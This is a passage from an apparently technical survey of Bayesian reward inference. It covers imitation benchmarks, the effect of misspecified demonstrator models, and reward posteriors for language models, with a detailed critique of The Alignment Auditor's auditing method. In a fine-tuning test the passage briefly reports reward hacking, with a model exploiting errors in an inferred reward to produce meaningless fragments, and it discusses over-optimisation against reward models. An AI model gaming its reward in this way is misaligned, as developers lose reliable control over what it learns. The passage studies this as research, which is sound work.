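| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 |

QVIRL and IQ-Learn score within the margin of error of each other in both games. Pong hardly separates the methods, since even behavioural cloning comes close to the maximum score of 21. The results show that QVIRL can handle images without losing much performance, which was the stated purpose of the experiments. Bajgar and colleagues call QVIRL the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, which is true among methods that learn from demonstrations alone. Bayesian REX had already inferred reward posteriors for Atari games, but it used ranked demonstrations and pre-trained image features.

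QVIRL's log-likelihoods are the best in the table, but they are still poor. Both games have six actions in their standard versions, so giving every action equal probability would score −1.79. If the reported figures are averages per action, as in the paper's other environments, this uniform guess would score higher than every method in both games, and QVIRL would be overconfident, though less so than the other methods. Part of its advantage comes from averaging over uncertain values, which moves the predicted probabilities closer to equal. The other methods predicted from single estimates, and dividing their action values by a suitable constant before applying the Boltzmann formula might have closed some of the gap.

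None of these experiments tests the reward distribution itself, so its calibration in these environments is unknown. Bajgar and colleagues ran ValueWalk on Lunar Lander in 2024 with a small neural network, which makes a rough reference posterior possible there, but the 2026 paper does not use one. Atari has no reference posterior. There is reason to doubt the calibration in the continuous environments, because the width of the reward distribution depends partly on the weight the user chooses for the divergence from the prior. In Lunar Lander and Highway, training also adjusts the prior. The kernel's standard deviation starts at 50 in one environment and 1 in the other, roughly matching the size of the true rewards, and the optimiser then changes it together with the posterior. The loss can fall because the prior has moved towards the current reward distribution, so the final width no longer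 reflects a belief held before the demonstrations.

Simulation-based calibration could test all this without a reference posterior, but every repetition needs a new reward function and a new demonstrator trained on it. Inference for Pong takes about 90 minutes on a GPU, so 100 repetitions would take 150 GPU-hours, plus the time to train the demonstrators. For Space Invaders, inference would take about 700 GPU-hours. Lunar Lander would need much less computation. The test would be more convincing if other researchers ran it, because QVIRL's developers ran every comparison described here between QVIRL and other methods.

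## When the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every posterior described so far relies on a model of how the demonstrator turns values into choices. If that model is wrong, even an exact posterior can concentrate on a wrong reward, and more demonstrations then narrow it further around that reward.

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between a reward of 4 now and a reward $x$ that arrives two steps later. An observer knows the immediate reward and that $\beta = 1$, and wants to infer $x$, whose true value is 10. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the demonstrator is impatient and has one of 0.5. Waiting is worth $0.5^2\times10 = 2.5$ to the demonstrator, 1.5 less than taking the 4, so they wait 18% of the time.

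The observer's model predicts waiting with probability $\sigma(0.81x - 4)$, which equals 18% when $x \approx 3.09$. With a Gaussian prior of mean 5 and standard deviation 5, the posterior after 1,000 choices is about $3.1 \pm 0.1$, so the true value is almost 70 posterior standard deviations away. The error also affects decisions, because a patient agent should wait under the true reward (8.1 against 4) but would take the immediate reward under the inferred value (2.5 against 4).

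This error is separate from the ones in earlier sections. The model has one unknown and the choices determine it, so there is no ambiguity. Data is plentiful, and numerical integration gives the exact posterior. A better variational method would bring the estimate closer to 3.09, not to 10.

As the number of choices grows, their average log-likelihood under a reward $r$ approaches a constant minus

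$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;r)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the model predicts for $r$. The posterior therefore concentrates on the rewards that minimise this divergence. The true reward is one of them if the model is right, but need not be if the model is wrong.

In the example, the divergence at $x = 3.09$ is zero, so the observer predicts further choices of the same kind perfectly. A different delay would reveal the error. If the reward came after one step, the demonstrator would wait 73% of the time, but the observer would predict 23%. If the observer sees equal numbers of both kinds of choice, the posterior concentrates near $x \approx 4.53$, which predicts waiting 42% of the time at the original delay and 52% at the one-step delay, instead of the correct 18% and 73%.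 The posterior is still narrow, at $\pm 0.05$ after 1,000 choices of each kind, so its width does not indicate that the fit is poor.

The fit is poor only because both choices share the same $x$. If the reward can vary freely with the state and action, the Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. The observer could then fit both rates exactly by inferring 3.09 in one situation and 5.56 in the other.

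*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured this kind of error in random MDPs and a simulated driving task. It compared inference using the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 10$. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between types of irrationality. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon, and a Boltzmann-based learner infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

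### Which deviations a Boltzmann-based learner tolerates

Skalse and Abate represent a model of the demonstrator as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes a function $f$, while the demonstrator really follows $g$. With unlimited data, the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ for the true reward $R^*$ and returns some reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. They call $f$ robust to misspecification with a different function $g$ if three conditions hold:

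- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
- Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
- Any two rewards that give the same policy under $f$ are equivalent.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

If the learner only needs the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates a demonstrator exactly when they take every action with positive probability and their most frequent actions in each state are the optimal ones. How their mistakes are distributed doesn't otherwise matter. The impatient demonstrator violates this condition, because they usually take the 4 when a patient agent should wait.

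If the learner needs the right ranking of policies, the only error it can safely make in the Boltzmann model is a wrong value of $\beta$. The true $\beta$ may depend on the reward function, as it would for someone who takes more care when more is at stake overall. But it must be the same in every state, so the learner can get the ranking wrong if the demonstrator is careful in some states and careless in others.

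Soft-optimal demonstrators can violate even the looser condition, because they value having options. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while another gives nothing and leads to a room with ten worthless actions, each of which ends the task. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a soft-optimal demonstrator values the second door at $0.9\ln10 = 2.07$ and picks it 74% of the time. A Boltzmann-based learner would infer that the second door is better. A learner that assumes perfect optimality does even worse, since Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no deviation.

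Even small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities break both forms of robustness. The theorem on discount factors applies to any model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, as long as actions have different effects in at least one state. The theorem on transitions applies to any model that depends only on the expected reward of each action. All the standard models meet these conditions.

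Even a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1. They prove that no bound below 0.5 on this error can be guaranteed, even if the assumed and true discount factors are arbitrarily close. This is because demonstrations are ambiguous. Rewards that produce the same behaviour under the demonstrator's discount factor can have different optimal policies under another, and so can rewards that the learner cannot tell apart under the discount factor it assumes. Since these two discount factors differ, the one we use to evaluate the inferred reward must differ from at least one of them.

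This is a worst case over all reward functions. The waiting example has only one unknown, so shaping cannot occur. If the demonstrator's discount factor were 0.9 and the observer assumed 0.89, the inferred reward would be 10.23 instead of 10.

A related theorem covers arbitrary small changes to the demonstrator's policy. It shows that no continuous model can guarantee a distance below 1, because two opposite rewards close to zero produce nearly the same random behaviour. In the two-action example, differences of 0.01 and −0.01 give choice probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75%. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof concerns only rewards this small, which are unlikely in practice.

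### Bounds on the error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove both a pessimistic and an optimistic result about the maximum-likelihood estimate of reward parameters $\theta$. A posterior concentrates around this estimate when data is plentiful and the parameters are identifiable.

The pessimistic theorem concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. The proof changes the demonstrator's policy only at the exact actions in the dataset, and Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

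Their optimistic theorem bounds the expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the estimate and $\theta^*$ the true value. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, meaning that under both the real and the assumed policy, the log-probability of every action curves downwards at a rate of at least $c > 0$ in every direction of parameter space.

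We can apply the bound to the waiting example by restricting $x$ to between 0 and 12. With a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.89, $c$ is about 0.0021 and the divergence about 0.00027. The bound then limits the typical error to about 0.5, and the actual error is 0.23. For the impatient demonstrator, the bound on the squared error is about 5,200, which is useless because no squared error in this range can exceed 144.

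The condition on $c$ also excludes the cases behind the negative theorems on discount factors. Potential shaping doesn't change the likelihood, so the likelihood has zero curvature in the shaping directions. The bound therefore applies only to families of rewards that rule out shaping, and Hong and colleagues assume that the data identifies a unique reward. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds, that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that two numerically close rewards can rank policies very differently.

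In experiments on gridworlds and Lunar Lander, including one with a bias derived from real human demonstrations, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the demonstrator model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. Together, the results suggest that a nearly correct model is often good enough when the family of rewards is small, but this depends on the true reward belonging to that family.

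### Can behaviour reveal the irrationality too?

An observer who doesn't trust the assumed model could try to infer the demonstrator's irrationality along with the reward. The difficulty is that many combinations fit. All of these explain why the demonstrator waits 18% of the time:

| Assumed demonstrator | Inferred delayed reward |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.5, $\beta = 1$ (correct) | 10 |
| Discount factor 0.9, $\beta = 1$ | 3.09 |
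| Discount factor 0.9, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.23 |
| Discount factor 0.9, $\beta = -1$ (prefers worse actions) | 6.79 |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that preferring simpler explanations is not enough to separate a demonstrator's preferences from their biases. For any behaviour, we can describe the demonstrator as perfectly rational with a reward for doing exactly what they do, as perfectly anti-rational with the opposite reward, or as having no preferences and following a habit. Each description is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. The true combination of preferences and biases must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler. The paper concludes that the observer needs assumptions about preferences that behaviour alone cannot supply.

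Description length is a weak basis for choosing between opposite preferences, even if the shortest description of someone's behaviour derives it from their preferences and biases. The degenerate descriptions would then be only slightly longer than the true one, and the difference could disappear in a different programming language.

A more practical reply is to restrict the possible irrationalities and vary the task. If the observer knows that the demonstrator discounts exponentially with $\beta = 1$, the two delays in the waiting example are enough to determine $\gamma$ and $x$. The rates of 18% and 73% imply $\gamma^2x = 2.5$ and $\gamma x = 5$, so $\gamma = 0.5$ and $x = 10$. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the restriction is the kind of assumption they say is necessary. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn more general biases from demonstrations on similar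 tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

### Guessing β too low or too high

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with wrong values of $\beta$ in an appendix to their 2026 paper. They picked four values that produced distinct behaviour in gridworlds, from random to optimal, and trained QVIRL with each value on demonstrations from each type of demonstrator. They used 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. They measured how much less probability the learner gave to the optimal action than the demonstrator did.

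With few demonstrations, QVIRL performed best with an assumed $\beta$ below the true value. With more demonstrations, the choice of $\beta$ explained more of the variation in the results. Overall, slightly underestimating $\beta$ was safer than overestimating it.

The two-action example suggests that this happens because a lower $\beta$ protects against inferring too much from a few choices. The prior limits the size of the rewards, and the model multiplies them by $\beta$, so a low $\beta$ keeps predictions closer to even. If the demonstrator chooses action 1 eight times out of ten, the most probable reward gives action 1 a probability of 66% at $\beta = 0.5$, 75% at $\beta = 1$ and 79% at $\beta = 3$.

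The experiment gives limited guidance on how to infer human rewards. Its demonstrators differed from the assumed model only in $\beta$, which is the error a Boltzmann-based learner tolerates best. The experiment also measured only predicted actions, not the inferred rewards or the width of the posterior.

### Remedies and their costs

Bajgar and colleagues suggest inferring $\beta$ together with the action values but leave this to future work. Because $\beta$ and the scale of the reward are confounded, the observer needs a known reward or an informative prior to separate them. In the waiting example, the known reward is the immediate reward of 4.

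Inferring $\beta$ can also hide an error in the discount factor. Suppose the observer still assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but lets $\beta$ vary. Then $\beta = 6$ and $x = 4.63$ reproduce the rates of 18% and 73% exactly. The inferred reward is still wrong, but the observer no longer sees the poor fit that could have exposed the error. Testing a three-step delay would expose it, since the demonstrator would wait 6% of the time and the model would predict 2%.

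Suppose the observer instead infers the discount factor, with $\beta$ fixed at 1 and only the two-step delay available. Any discount factor between 0.5 and 0.9 then fits the demonstrations if paired with the right reward, which falls from 10 at 0.5 to 3.09 at 0.9. The posterior becomes much wider and includes the true values. Ambiguity replaces the error caused by the wrong model, and the observer can see this ambiguity and reduce it with demonstrations at other delays. A factorised approximation would again understate the uncertainty.

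Tempering the likelihood means raising it to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_\eta(r\mid\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\mathcal{D}\mid r)^\eta\,p(r).$$

Tempering, which raises the likelihood to the power $\eta$, is easy in variational inference because multiplying the divergence term of the ELBO by $1/\eta$ has the same effect. With $\eta = 0.01$, a thousand choices count as ten. The posterior in the waiting example widens from $3.1\pm0.1$ to about $3\pm1$, which still practically excludes 10. Tempering makes the observer less confident but does not correct the bias, and it discards information even when the model is right. Tempering also differs from lowering $\beta$, which would move the best-fitting reward to 1.23 at $\beta = 0.5$. To choose $\eta$ well, the observer would need similar tasks in which the true reward is known.

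A richer model of the demonstrator can remove the bias itself. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that some irrational demonstrators even reveal more about their reward than an optimal one does, if the learner knows the type of irrationality. But the richer model's additional assumptions can be wrong too, and some realistic models are much harder to compute with.

Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, fits human behaviour better than exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate it with a gym membership and $k = 1$. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. Before buying, the person values the plan at $-1-8+10 = 1$, so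 they buy the membership. After buying, they value exercising at $-16+15 = -1$, so they go home. An exponential discounter would not change their mind this way, so a learner that assumes exponential discounting might infer that the person enjoys buying memberships.

A model of such a person must specify whether they foresee their own change of mind. It also can't use the shortcut by which ValueWalk and QVIRL avoid planning, because that shortcut assumes a fixed discount factor between successive values. For the gym member, the rest of the plan is worth $-8+10 = 2$ before buying and −1 afterwards, so no discount factor connects the two. Skalse and Abate show that, even with the right model, the behaviour of non-exponential discounters does not generally contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

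## Reward posteriors for language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers have begun to infer reward distributions from such text, either to train language models or to identify the objectives they learned in training. Both uses require describing text generation as a decision problem, and there are two ways to do that.

### Tokens or whole answers

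In the token-by-token version, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Choosing a token appends it to the text, so the transitions are deterministic and known. Planning is still infeasible, because the $Q^*$ of a token depends on the best possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens.

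The alternative is to treat a whole answer as a single action, with the prompt as the state. The task ends once the answer is complete, so there is no next state and $Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a)$, as in the two-action example from the first section. This removes the need for planning, but the reward no longer indicates which part of an answer was good or bad.

The number of possible answers still causes trouble, because the denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood sums over all of them. Comparing two answers avoids this. If a demonstrator prefers answer $o^+$ to answer $o^-$, the denominator has only two terms, and the likelihood is

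$$p(o^+ \succ o^-\mid R) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[R(o^+) - R(o^-)]\bigr).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It is the usual model for learning rewards from human preferences, and Bayesian REX applied it to ranked trajectories. As in the two-action example, it does not determine the overall level of the reward.

### Approximated Variational Alignment

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* introduces AVA, which applies AVRIL token by token. AVA adds two outputs to a transformer language model. One gives an action value for every possible next token, and the other gives a mean and standard deviation for the reward of the text so far.

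The version for demonstrations, AVA-d, uses AVRIL's objective unchanged. Its first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the demonstrated text. The version for preferences, AVA-p, learns from pairs of a chosen text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$. Apart from a weight on the first two terms, it maximises

$$\sum_{(y^+,y^-)}\sum_t\Bigl[\log B(y^+_{t+1}\mid y^+_{1:t}) - \log B(y^-_{t+1}\mid y^-_{1:t}) - d_t + \lambda\log q_\phi(\delta_t)\Bigr],$$

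where $B$ is the Boltzmann probability of a token, $d_t$ the divergence from the prior and $\delta_t$ the reward that successive action values imply. A further term raises the mean reward at the end of the chosen text above that of the rejected one.

The second term in AVA-p's objective is derived from a variational bound, but the bound contains a different term, $\log[1 - p(\text{rejected texts}\mid R)]$. Any particular text is improbable, so this term is almost zero. If a 20-token text has a probability of 0.5 per token, its total probability is about $10^{-6}$. The term in the bound is then about $-10^{-6}$, whereas the term in the objective is 13.9. AVA-p therefore pushes down the probability of rejected text strongly, while the bound would barely affect it. This may be useful for training, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem.

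AVA can also take its action values from a pre-trained language model. It applies a log-softmax to $\alpha\pi$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability for each token and the user tunes $\alpha$. Inverting the Boltzmann formula would instead give $Q = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi$ plus a constant. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\alpha = 1$, their AVA values differ by only 0.8, so the Boltzmann formula at $\beta = 1$ gives the first token a probability of 69% instead of 90%.

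The main test measured accuracy, or how often a learned reward ranked the chosen text above the rejected one. The researchers trained small reward models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and BART-base (140 million), on three preference datasets. The table gives the accuracy in percent. Preference Transformer is an earlier method that also assigns rewards to intermediate steps.

| Method | Harmless, GPT-2 | Harmless, BART | Helpful, GPT-2 | Helpful, BART | Summaries, GPT-2 | Summaries, BART |
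|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.0 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Preference Transformer | 70.3 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| AVA-p | 70.3 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| AVA-d | 70.5 | 70.4 | 69.8 | 69.2 | 62.1 | 59.0 |

AVA-p beat Bradley–Terry in every case, by 0.3 to 7.3 points. AVA-d did surprisingly well given that it saw only the chosen texts. The tests of individual components are harder to trust. AVA-d and a variant of AVA-p that keeps the comparison term have the same accuracy, to two decimals, in five of the six columns. Two other variants, with different components removed, also match each other in five of the six. Either someone copied rows by mistake or the removed components made almost no difference.

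The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers used the rewards to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On harmlessness, AVA-p won 9.2% of comparisons with a model trained with a Bradley–Terry reward and lost 9.1%. On summaries, it won 18.5% and lost 15.2%. The rest were ties. Training the language model directly on preferences gave similarly narrow margins over the standard method, direct preference optimisation. AVA-d did better on general instructions, where it won 58.1% of comparisons with supervised fine-tuning and lost 34.7%. According to its checklist, the paper reports no measures of variation or significance tests.

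Like AVRIL's imitation scores, these results don't test the width of the reward distribution, because the accuracy measure and the fine-tuning both use only the mean reward. AVA also inherits the problems with AVRIL's variances described earlier.

### Distillation with an inferred reward

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a large "teacher". *X-KD*, from February 2026, adds AVRIL's two reward terms to the usual distillation loss. The stated aim is to recover the reward function on which the teacher learned, so that the student can learn from it too. For each text, the method minimises

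$$D(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student}) + \sum_t\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi\,\|\,p) - \lambda\log q_\phi(\delta_t)\bigr],$$

with $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$. The action values come from the student's probabilities by the same log-softmax as in AVA, with $\alpha = 1$.

The T5 models in the experiments have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the denominator of the softmax is practically constant. With these settings, the implied reward for a token is therefore the student's probability for that token minus the student's probability for the next one. If the student gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the implied rewards for the first two are 0.5 and −0.4. These rewards measure changes in the student's confidence, which have no obvious connection to the teacher's training.

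The reward distribution hardly responds even to them. With a standard normal prior, the formula from the AVRIL section gives it a mean of about $0.001\,\delta_t$ and a variance between 0.999 and 1, so it is almost exactly the prior. Its only effect on the student is a penalty of at most 0.0005 per token on changes in confidence.

The measured gains were small. When distilling T5-large (780 million parameters) into T5-small (77 million), the full method scored 13.81 on summarisation and 26.73 on translation, compared with 13.62 and 26.61 for the same distillation without reward terms. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems stayed at 12.35% with T5-small as the student and rose from 13.48% to 13.63% with T5-base, about two more correct answers out of roughly 1,300. The main results have no error bars.

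A further experiment casts doubt on whether the penalty caused these gains. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the penalty about a hundredfold. If the penalty were responsible, the scores should have fallen back to the baselines, but they stayed above them. The paper acknowledges that performance is sensitive to $\lambda$ and that the work focuses less on teachers whose internal probabilities are unavailable.

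### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a reward posterior to investigate what a language model has learned to pursue. Bou and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The procedure treats each answer as a single action:

1. Take an untuned model and train a copy of it by reinforcement learning to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier provides the reward, and a penalty keeps the copy close to the original.
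2. Give both models the same prompts and collect a continuation of about 20 tokens from each.
3. Convert each continuation $o$ into a list of features $\phi(o)$ by averaging the language model's internal states. These features stay fixed.
4. Assume a linear reward, $R(o) = \theta^\top\phi(o)$, with an independent Gaussian prior on each weight.
5. Treat the tuned model's answer as the preferred one in every pair, and use the Bradley–Terry likelihood.
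6. Fit a factorised Gaussian over the weights by maximising the ELBO for 3,000 steps.

They split the pairs into five equal parts and repeat the last step for each, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

Nobody actually chose between the two answers, so the Bradley–Terry model needs a justification, which the paper does not give. One exists if the reinforcement learning reached its optimum. With a penalty of strength $\tau$ for departing from the untuned model $\pi_B$, the best tuned model is

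$$\pi_E(o) \;\propto\; \pi_B(o)\,\exp\bigl(R^*(o)/\tau\bigr).$$

Given two answers $a$ and $b$, one from each model, the probability that the tuned model wrote $a$ is

$$\frac{\pi_E(a)\,\pi_B(b)}{\pi_E(a)\,\pi_B(b) + \pi_E(b)\,\pi_B(a)} = \sigma\Bigl(\frac{R^*(a)-R^*(b)}{\tau}\Bigr),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1/\tau$. The untuned model's probabilities cancel, so the inferred reward describes only what the tuning changed. An auditor would learn nothing this way about objectives that the model already had before tuning. If training stopped short of the optimum, the method recovers the difference between the two models' behaviour, which may not match the reward that the developers used.

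### Separation, accuracy and calibration

The researchers tested models from 70 million parameters up to Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran the procedure on a helpfulness dataset, replacing the toxicity classifier with a helpfulness reward model.

| Measure | Toxicity, Llama 1B | Toxicity, Llama 8B | Helpfulness, Llama 1B | Helpfulness, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
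| Area under the curve, single answers | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Brier score, pairs | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a random non-toxic answer gets a higher reward than a random toxic one. It was 0.92 for the larger model, so the inferred reward is a good toxicity detector. The average rewards of toxic and non-toxic answers were 1.3 standard deviations apart for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. The larger model brought almost no improvement on helpfulness.

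Bou and colleagues describe the pairwise predictions as well calibrated, but the figures in the table are inconsistent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A wrong prediction gives the correct outcome a probability below 0.5, so its squared error is more than 0.25. With an accuracy of 0.752, the wrong predictions alone would bring the average to at least 0.062, above the reported 0.053. All four columns have this problem. The accuracy and the Brier score must describe different predictions or different labels, and the paper doesn't explain which, so the calibration figures are hard to interpret.

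The researchers then used the posterior mean as the reward for training the untuned model. Using the mean from any round after the first reduced toxicity about as much as training with the original classifier did. With the mean from the first round, the model exploited errors in the reward and produced non-toxic but meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". This experiment is the best evidence that the inferred reward is useful, because a classifier that can sort existing answers might still fail once a model optimises against it. But the training did not use the width of the posterior, and an ordinary point estimate from the same pairs might have worked equally well.

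### Whether the posterior shows less ambiguity

Bou and colleagues' central claim is that the five rounds systematically reduce non-identifiability. They measure non-identifiability by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which for a factorised Gaussian is the sum of the log variances. The log-determinant fell in every round. They call such a steady decrease concrete evidence of reduced ambiguity, and say that an increase would point to conflicting data or a misspecified reward.

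However, the model guarantees the decrease. Write $v_i$ for the variance of weight $i$ and $\Delta\phi$ for the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair. At the maximum of the ELBO,

$$\frac{1}{v_i} = \frac{1}{v_i^{\text{prior}}} + \mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\sum_{\text{pairs}}\beta^2\,\Delta\phi_i^2\;p\,(1-p)\Bigr],$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability for the pair. The last term cannot be negative, so no round that converges can widen the posterior, whatever the data. If we swapped the answers in a random half of the pairs, the log-determinant would still fall. It would probably fall faster, because $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even prediction and only 0.09 for a confident one at 90%.

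An appendix compares the five rounds with a single round for Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy was similar (0.760 for one round, 0.752 for five), but the log-determinant was −196 for one round and −897 for five. The paper concludes that sequential updating makes the reward more identifiable. Exact Bayesian updating cannot have this effect, because multiplying the prior by the likelihoods of all five parts gives the same posterior whether it is done in one step or five. The factorised approximation should behave similarly, because the equation above sums the pairs' contributions, which change only as much as the predictions do.

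Two explanations remain. The single round may have used only a fifth of the pairs, or the optimiser may have stopped before converging, since five rounds have 15,000 steps in total and one round has 3,000. The appendix gives neither the number of pairs nor the number of steps for the single round. Elsewhere the paper uses "single-round" for the first of the five rounds, which supports the first explanation. But it also reports that accuracy rises from round to round, so the first round should be less accurate than the final one, and the single round was more accurate.

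A rough calculation cannot separate the two explanations either. The model's internal states have 2,048 numbers, so there should be 2,048 weights. If each has a prior variance of 1, the log-determinant starts at 0, and −196 means a typical weight keeps 91% of its prior variance. Five times as many pairs would then give about −833, while an optimiser that kept drifting at the same rate for five times as many steps would give −980. The reported −897 lies between these two values.

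Neither explanation supports the claim. If more data caused the result, a single fit to all the pairs would have achieved the same thing. If incomplete optimisation caused it, the log-determinant partly measures how far the optimisation has progressed. Running a single fit on all the pairs until it converges would show which explanation is right.

On the same assumption about the prior, a typical weight keeps 65% of its prior variance after all five rounds. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 4,096-dimensional hidden states, it keeps 73%. The larger model's log-determinant is lower only because it is a sum of twice as many terms, but the paper treats the lower value as a sign that the larger model's reward is more identifiable.

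### Why a factorised posterior hides ambiguity

A factorised Gaussian measures ambiguity poorly, even when it has fully converged. Suppose two features always have the same value. The data can then determine the sum of their weights but not their difference. The results below assume that each weight has a prior variance of 1 and that the pairs contribute a curvature of 100.

| Quantity | Exact Gaussian posterior | Factorised Gaussian |
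|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | 2 (same as the prior) | 0.02 |
| Log-determinant | −5.3 | −9.2 |

The factorised Gaussian assigns very little variance to a quantity that no amount of data can determine, as it did to the sum of the rewards in the two-action example. The internal states of language models usually contain many overlapping features, so the error could be large. The exact log-determinant also falls, because reducing the variance in one direction lowers the total even though the ambiguity is unchanged.

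An auditor should instead look for directions in weight space where the posterior variance is nearly equal to the prior variance. This requires the covariances between weights, which are practical to compute for a linear reward. With 2,048 weights, the full covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that report uncertainty, includes a linear reward of this kind, with a Laplace approximation that keeps the correlations.

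### The correlation with distance from the training data

Bou and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could use the posterior to detect unfamiliar text. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the inferred reward rose for the resulting answers. Across answers, the variance correlated at 0.989 with the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, a measure of how unusual an answer's features are given their normal spread. They take this as confirmation that "the model is aware of its own uncertainty".

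Most of the correlation may come from the formula for the variance. For a linear reward with a factorised posterior,

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(o)^2.$$

The researchers standardised every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data. If the features are also uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is $\sum_i\phi_i(o)^2$, the same sum without the $v_i$. Under a standard normal prior, all the $v_i$ are 1, so the correlation is perfect before training. If training leaves the variances spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8 and the features are Gaussian, the correlation is still 0.99.

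The link would be looser if the features were strongly correlated and the distance accounted for this, but the paper doesn't specify how the distance was computed. Either way, doubling all of an answer's features quadruples both quantities, so answers with extreme features score high on both. The correlation therefore cannot show that the variance represents real ambiguity about the reward.

The variance may still be a practical warning signal. It separated answers with inserted keywords from normal ones with an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the posterior mean and about 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. The comparison leaves out the most relevant alternative, the Mahalanobis distance itself, which requires no reward inference.

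Bou and colleagues say that a linear reward on fixed features is too restrictive for complex behaviour, and that weak features can hide the structure of a task. They also note that they used a classifier as the true reward and tested only small and medium-sized models. They propose nonlinear rewards, priors that favour few relevant features, and active selection of data. There appears to be no published reply to the paper or independent replication.

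### Bayesian reward models trained on human preferences

Related work puts a posterior on reward models that learn from people's choices. Its main purpose is to prevent over-optimisation, in which a language model finds answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), Yang and colleagues did this in 2024 with a Laplace approximation over adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. They used the resulting uncertainty to reduce over-optimisation when choosing the best of several sampled answers, whereas AVA and the Alignment Auditor's fine-tuning test make no use of the posterior's width. The 2026 paper trains a variational model that infers a reward posterior from a few examples in the prompt, so a user can change the reward without retraining.

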